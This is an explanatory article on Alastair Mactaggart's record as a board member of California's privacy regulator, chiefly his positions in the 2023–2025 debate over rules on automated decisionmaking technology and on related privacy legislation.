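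Soltani became the new agency's first executive director in October 2021, and CPPA (2024) announced that he would leave in January 2025. He now works as an independent researcher and consultant, according to EPIC's *Ashkan Soltani*. The campaign group's website still lists Swanson and Celine Mactaggart in their old roles, but those titles may be out of date, since the site still offers lawn signs for Proposition 24.

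Arney was still explaining the law to attorneys in November 2025, in the California Lawyers Association's *What Were You Thinking!?* (2025), which listed him as co-author of both the CCPA and Proposition 24. Ross set up her own firm, MSR Strategies, in 2018 and became chief privacy officer of OSOM Products in 2021, according to The Org, a website that compiles career histories. Her speaker biography at USENIX, a computing association, describes her as "the co-author of the California Consumer Privacy Act".

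## What has he done as a member of California's privacy regulator?

California Attorney General Rob Bonta appointed Mactaggart to the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency in October 2022, two years after Proposition 24 created the agency. According to Bloomberg Law's *Mactaggart Joins California Privacy Protection Agency Board* (2022), he replaced Angela Sierra, an appointee of the previous Attorney General, Xavier Becerra. Sierra moved to a state board on racial and identity profiling.

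A board member has little power alone. The five members vote on the text of regulations, whether the agency should support a bill in the legislature, what the staff should work on next and who should run the agency. State law requires them to do most of this in public, so there are long transcripts of Mactaggart arguing with his colleagues.

He was still a member in late 2026. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) lists him for a meeting on November 5 and 6, and nothing suggests he has left since.

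It is unclear whether he still chairs Californians for Consumer Privacy. The group's statement on his appointment called him its "Board Chair and Founder" (Californians for Consumer Privacy, 2022), and an undated IAPP profile lists that post alongside his seat at the agency. His official CalPrivacy biography calls him only the founder. He may have given up the chair, or the biography may omit it.

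Mactaggart's roles as chair of a campaign group and member of the regulator could look awkward together, since the group may press for rules on which he then votes. The press has written more about the novelty of a campaigner enforcing a law he wrote. Bloomberg Law headlined its 2023 profile with his assurance that he was not in the technology industry's pocket. But he mostly sided with business in the agency's longest dispute.

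### The rules on automated decisions

That dispute was about automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), the regulations' term for software that processes personal information to make, or help make, decisions about people. The term covers programs that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, whether or not they use artificial intelligence.

Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The rules had to let people opt out of a business's use of ADMT and find out how the business had used it on them. The rules also had to cover profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as performance at work. But the measure did not define ADMT, so the board had to decide how much software the rules would cover.

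The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023) records the debate over a broad draft that the staff presented in December 2023. The draft would require a business to tell people before using ADMT on them, let them refuse, and explain the result to those who asked. These duties would apply only when a business used ADMT to make significant decisions, such as whether to offer someone a job, or to profile workers, students, or people in public places, or for behavioral advertising. The staff also offered the board two further options, covering the profiling of children under 16 and the use of personal data to train the software.

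Mactaggart liked much of this. He called himself "a big, huge fan" of including behavioral advertising, and he wanted public comment on the options for children and training. He objected mainly to letting employees opt out of workplace software, saying "We're a privacy agency," not a human resources agency. He said the definition of profiling would cover even a badge that recorded when someone arrived at work. He also described a call center where one employee took two calls an hour and the average was 27, and asked why the slow employee should be able to refuse to be measured.

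He did want some limits on employers. He said that workers should know about any monitoring, and that employers should not monitor them outside work or on their own phones. He thought it offensive for a company to look for employees with medical problems before choosing whom to lay off, or to track those who were organizing a union. He suggested asking whether an employee would reasonably expect the monitoring.

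The chair, Jennifer Urban, a law professor at Berkeley, doubted that the line was so easy to draw. Mactaggart had used truck drivers as an example of people whom employers should monitor for safety. Urban cited Professor Karen Levy's research on long-haul drivers and said the surveillance was partly meant to make them drive faster and rest less. A staff lawyer added that people can leave a website much more easily than a job. Her example was an interviewer who uses software to read an applicant's emotions. Under the draft, the applicant could refuse and still be considered for the job.

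Mactaggart also objected to the exception for services that a customer has asked for. Someone who orders a car through an app can hardly opt out of the software that sends it, but the draft let the company refuse the opt-out only if it could show that it had no reasonable alternative to the software. He thought this requirement treated automation as bad, whereas he considered it "a tool or a weapon", depending on its use. He also worried that an employer with 10,000 applicants would have to keep all their details in case rejected applicants asked for reasons, which would be worse for their privacy.

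At the end of the discussion he voted with the other four members to have the staff revise the draft.

### Two votes against

The revised draft came back to the board on March 8, 2024. IAPP's *After contentious meeting CPPA moves AI rules forward* reports that members voted 3-2 to start the paperwork for formal rulemaking, with Mactaggart and Lydia de la Torre against. By then he was also criticizing the rules on risk assessments, in which a company weighs the dangers of how it uses personal data. He said nearly every business under the law would have to do one, when "we should be focusing on really where the heightened risk is." Vinhcent Le, who voted for the draft, replied that many of the organizations calling it too broad had an interest in avoiding it.

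The next vote came on November 8, 2024, after de la Torre had left and Drew Liebert, a former legislative lawyer, had joined. The package now included cybersecurity audits and rules for insurers as well as risk assessments and ADMT. The agency's economists put the cost to businesses at $3.5 billion. Mactaggart supported the audits but wanted to remove the articles on risk assessments and ADMT.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2024) records his case against them. He said the board was "setting up a terrible architecture" that would do nothing for privacy. He imagined a customer asking a hotel to book a room without using its booking software, or asking Amazon to deliver a package without using its delivery software. The companies would refuse, he said, but would first have to build a system to receive and reject such requests.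 He also complained that the board was using "10 lines in a 60 page bill" to "backwards regulate AI". He thought that AI needed regulation but that the legislature was already working on it.

Some of Mactaggart's examples may have been wrong. Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, told the meeting that the rules would not cover several examples people had raised that day, though he did not say whose they were.

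Mactaggart had also changed his mind about advertising. In December 2023 he welcomed an opt-out from behavioral advertising, just after staff explained that it would cover more than tracking across different companies' sites. Eleven months later he objected that people could stop a business from using what it knew about its own customers to advertise to them, which he said "was never, and is not the intention of the bill". He also feared that the draft would cover contextual advertising, which he had long favored as less intrusive.

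Mactaggart proposed two changes to the rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The first would apply the rules when a company denies someone an essential service, such as a loan, and not whenever software helps to provide one. The second would give people no right to opt out where a human was "materially involved" in the decision.

Urban and Le said they liked many of his ideas. Le agreed that the draft needed narrowing and said he did not want risk assessments for hotel bookings. The disagreement was largely about timing. Laird said that reworking the draft could take another six to nine months, and that the board could make any changes it wanted after formal rulemaking began. Mactaggart answered that he had heard such promises for a year and that little had changed.

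Liebert was unwilling to leave the matter to the legislature. He said he had worked there for 20 years and thought the board was giving the subject far more careful attention than legislators could. But he expected major changes and reserved the right to vote no at the end. Urban pointed out that the board had a legal duty to write the rules, and that the California Chamber of Commerce had already sued it for being late with others, according to IAPP's *CPPA to initiate formal ADMT rulemaking process*.

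The board voted 4-1 to begin formal rulemaking, with Mactaggart casting the only vote against. Miller (2024) notes in *California privacy regulator advances automated decision-making rules* that his concerns echoed those of businesses and other groups. At least two of the four members who voted in favor had said they expected to narrow the draft, so he was less isolated than he appears from the vote.

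### From "facilitate" to "replace"

The board narrowed the draft rules in 2025, after months of public comment. It dropped the opt-outs for training, behavioral advertising and workplace profiling, leaving only those for significant decisions in fields such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. It also changed the definition of automated decisionmaking technology. The 2024 draft included software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the final rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking.

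Suppose 500 people apply for a job, software gives each a score, and a manager decides whom to interview. Under the 2024 draft, the software counted as ADMT if the score was a key factor in the manager's decision, even if the manager read every application. The company would have had to tell all 500 applicants about the software in advance and explain the result to any who asked. It would also have had to let them opt out, unless it qualified for an exception, for example by letting them appeal to a human.

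Under the final rules, the answer depends on what the manager does. The software falls outside the definition if the manager knows how to interpret the score, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to overrule it. The ADMT rules then don't require the company to give applicants any of those three things. If the manager simply interviews everyone who scores above 70, the software has in effect made the decision, and the rules apply. They also apply to anyone the software rejects before the manager looks at the list.

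The change matters because a manager's review may not catch a bad score. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told the November 2024 meeting about a hiring tool from Retorio that rated applicants more highly if they had a bookshelf behind them in their video interview. A manager who did not know to ignore that score might review every application conscientiously and still prefer the people with bookshelves, and applicants would have no way to tell whether their manager knew.

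The board adopted the final package unanimously on July 24, 2025, so Mactaggart voted for it. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the rules on that technology. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to finish risk assessments for activities already under way, and the first cybersecurity audit reports are due in April 2028.

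The new definition is close to what Mactaggart had asked for, since it exempts decisions in which a human plays a real part. That does not show that he caused the change, because industry groups had asked for much the same thing and his colleagues had already said the draft was too broad. He also did not get everything he wanted, as the rules still cover decisions to provide a service as well as decisions to deny one. In other respects the rules became narrower than he had once wanted, since they no longer include the advertising and training opt-outs he had favored in 2023.

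### Watered down, or brought back within the law?

In March 2024, Consumer Watchdog, which had supported Proposition 24, noted the irony in *Are Draft AI Regs Too Strong or Too Weak* that Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for the measure, was now saying that some of the rules to carry it out went too far. The charge that the board watered down the rules accurately describes the change in the text, because people can refuse or question fewer uses of software than under the earlier drafts.

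Mactaggart responded that the drafts went beyond what voters had approved. He told the board in November 2024 that Proposition 24's language on automated decision-making technology came directly from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. That article concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing. He said California's measure was intended to do the same, and that Colorado's law also excluded decisions involving humans.

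Proposition 24 does not contain the word "solely", and Urban said she understood that someone had deliberately taken it out. The agency's staff had also told the board in 2023 that the California law was not limited to fully automated decisions. Mactaggart wrote the measure and knows what he meant by it, but voters approved the text, and a drafter who wanted to keep the limit would probably have kept the word when copying the provision. Urban also worried that companies could escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions by pretending that a person was involved. The final rules partly address this by setting conditions on what the reviewer must know and do.

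His argument on advertising was stronger. Proposition 24 already let people opt out of advertising, but only when it involved tracking across different businesses. Letting customers opt out of a company's own advertising to them would have meant using a general provision on automated decisions to create a right that the measure's detailed advertising provisions had left out.

### Soltani, Kemp and the deletion platform

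Ashkan Soltani, Mactaggart's former consultant, ran the agency for most of this dispute. The board had appointed him by 3 votes to 2, a year before Mactaggart joined. He built a staff of 45 in seven divisions, and when he resigned he said the agency had dozens of open investigations, according to IAPP.

Soltani announced his departure at the end of the same November 2024 meeting at which Mactaggart cast his lone vote. Earlier that day, Mactaggart had praised Soltani's "incredible technical skills" in working on a platform that would let people use a single request to tell every registered data broker to delete their information. Data brokers trade in information about people they don't deal with directly.

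The next director, Tom Kemp, had been a full-time volunteer on the 2020 campaign for Proposition 24. The deletion platform opened to the public under him in January 2026, and more than 600,000 Californians were using it by November, when he announced that he too was leaving (Smalley, 2026, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*). Mactaggart supported the platform, but the 2023 Delete Act established it and the agency's staff built it.

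### Other positions on privacy law

Mactaggart's votes against the ADMT rules could give the impression that he had switched to the industry's side. He seems to have known this. Just before the November 2024 vote, he asked to speak about another subject "so everybody doesn't think I'm entirely pro business here".

AB 3048 would have required browsers and phones to include a simple setting for opting out of the sale of personal data. Without one, people have to object to each company separately or install extra software. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the bill in September of that year. Mactaggart blamed a campaign to frighten advertisers, which he called "nothing short of appalling", and compared companies that mine personal data to tobacco companies. He named no company, because he understood that board members should not single one out, and he offered no evidence about who had organized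 the campaign. He admitted that he had done little for the bill himself because he had believed large companies when they said they now supported privacy laws.

He hoped the bill's author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, would try again. Lowenthal did, and a similar law, AB 566, requires browsers to offer the setting from January 2027.

On smaller questions, Mactaggart has sometimes asked for stricter rules and sometimes for looser ones. At the December 2023 meeting, he wanted people to see an app's privacy link before downloading it, and he wanted a rule that leaving a pop-up unanswered does not count as consent. He was also concerned about a clause that let companies use sensitive data to "prevent" security incidents, since a company could always claim that it might need the data someday. But when the staff proposed to treat all information about children under 16 as sensitive, he asked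 them to limit this to cases where a company actually knew the child's age. He feared that companies would otherwise have to start checking everyone's age.

His votes on bills in 2026 are harder to establish. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) transcript for May 1 lists him as attending by video. That day the board decided to support AB 1542, which would ban the sale and sharing of sensitive personal information, according to a California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) press release. The bill would go much further than Proposition 24, which only lets people object. The board's decision does not show how Mactaggart voted or what he thinks of a ban.

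He has been clearer about federal preemption, in which a law passed by Congress overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2019 he said that a national privacy law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could add stronger protections. In his statement on joining the board in 2022, he warned that the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would "preempt all of California's hard-won privacy protections". The bill never passed. Companies generally prefer a single national standard to a different law in each state, but such a standard would put the results of both Mactaggart's campaigns at risk. The limit on amendments that he wrote into Proposition 24 restrains only the state legislature, and Congress could override the whole law by an ordinary vote.

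The agency has taken the same side. At its May 2026 meeting, the board treated federal proposals as a serious risk to California's protections, according to *May Flowers Bring Fresh Insight from CalPrivacy* (2026) by the law firm Alston & Bird.
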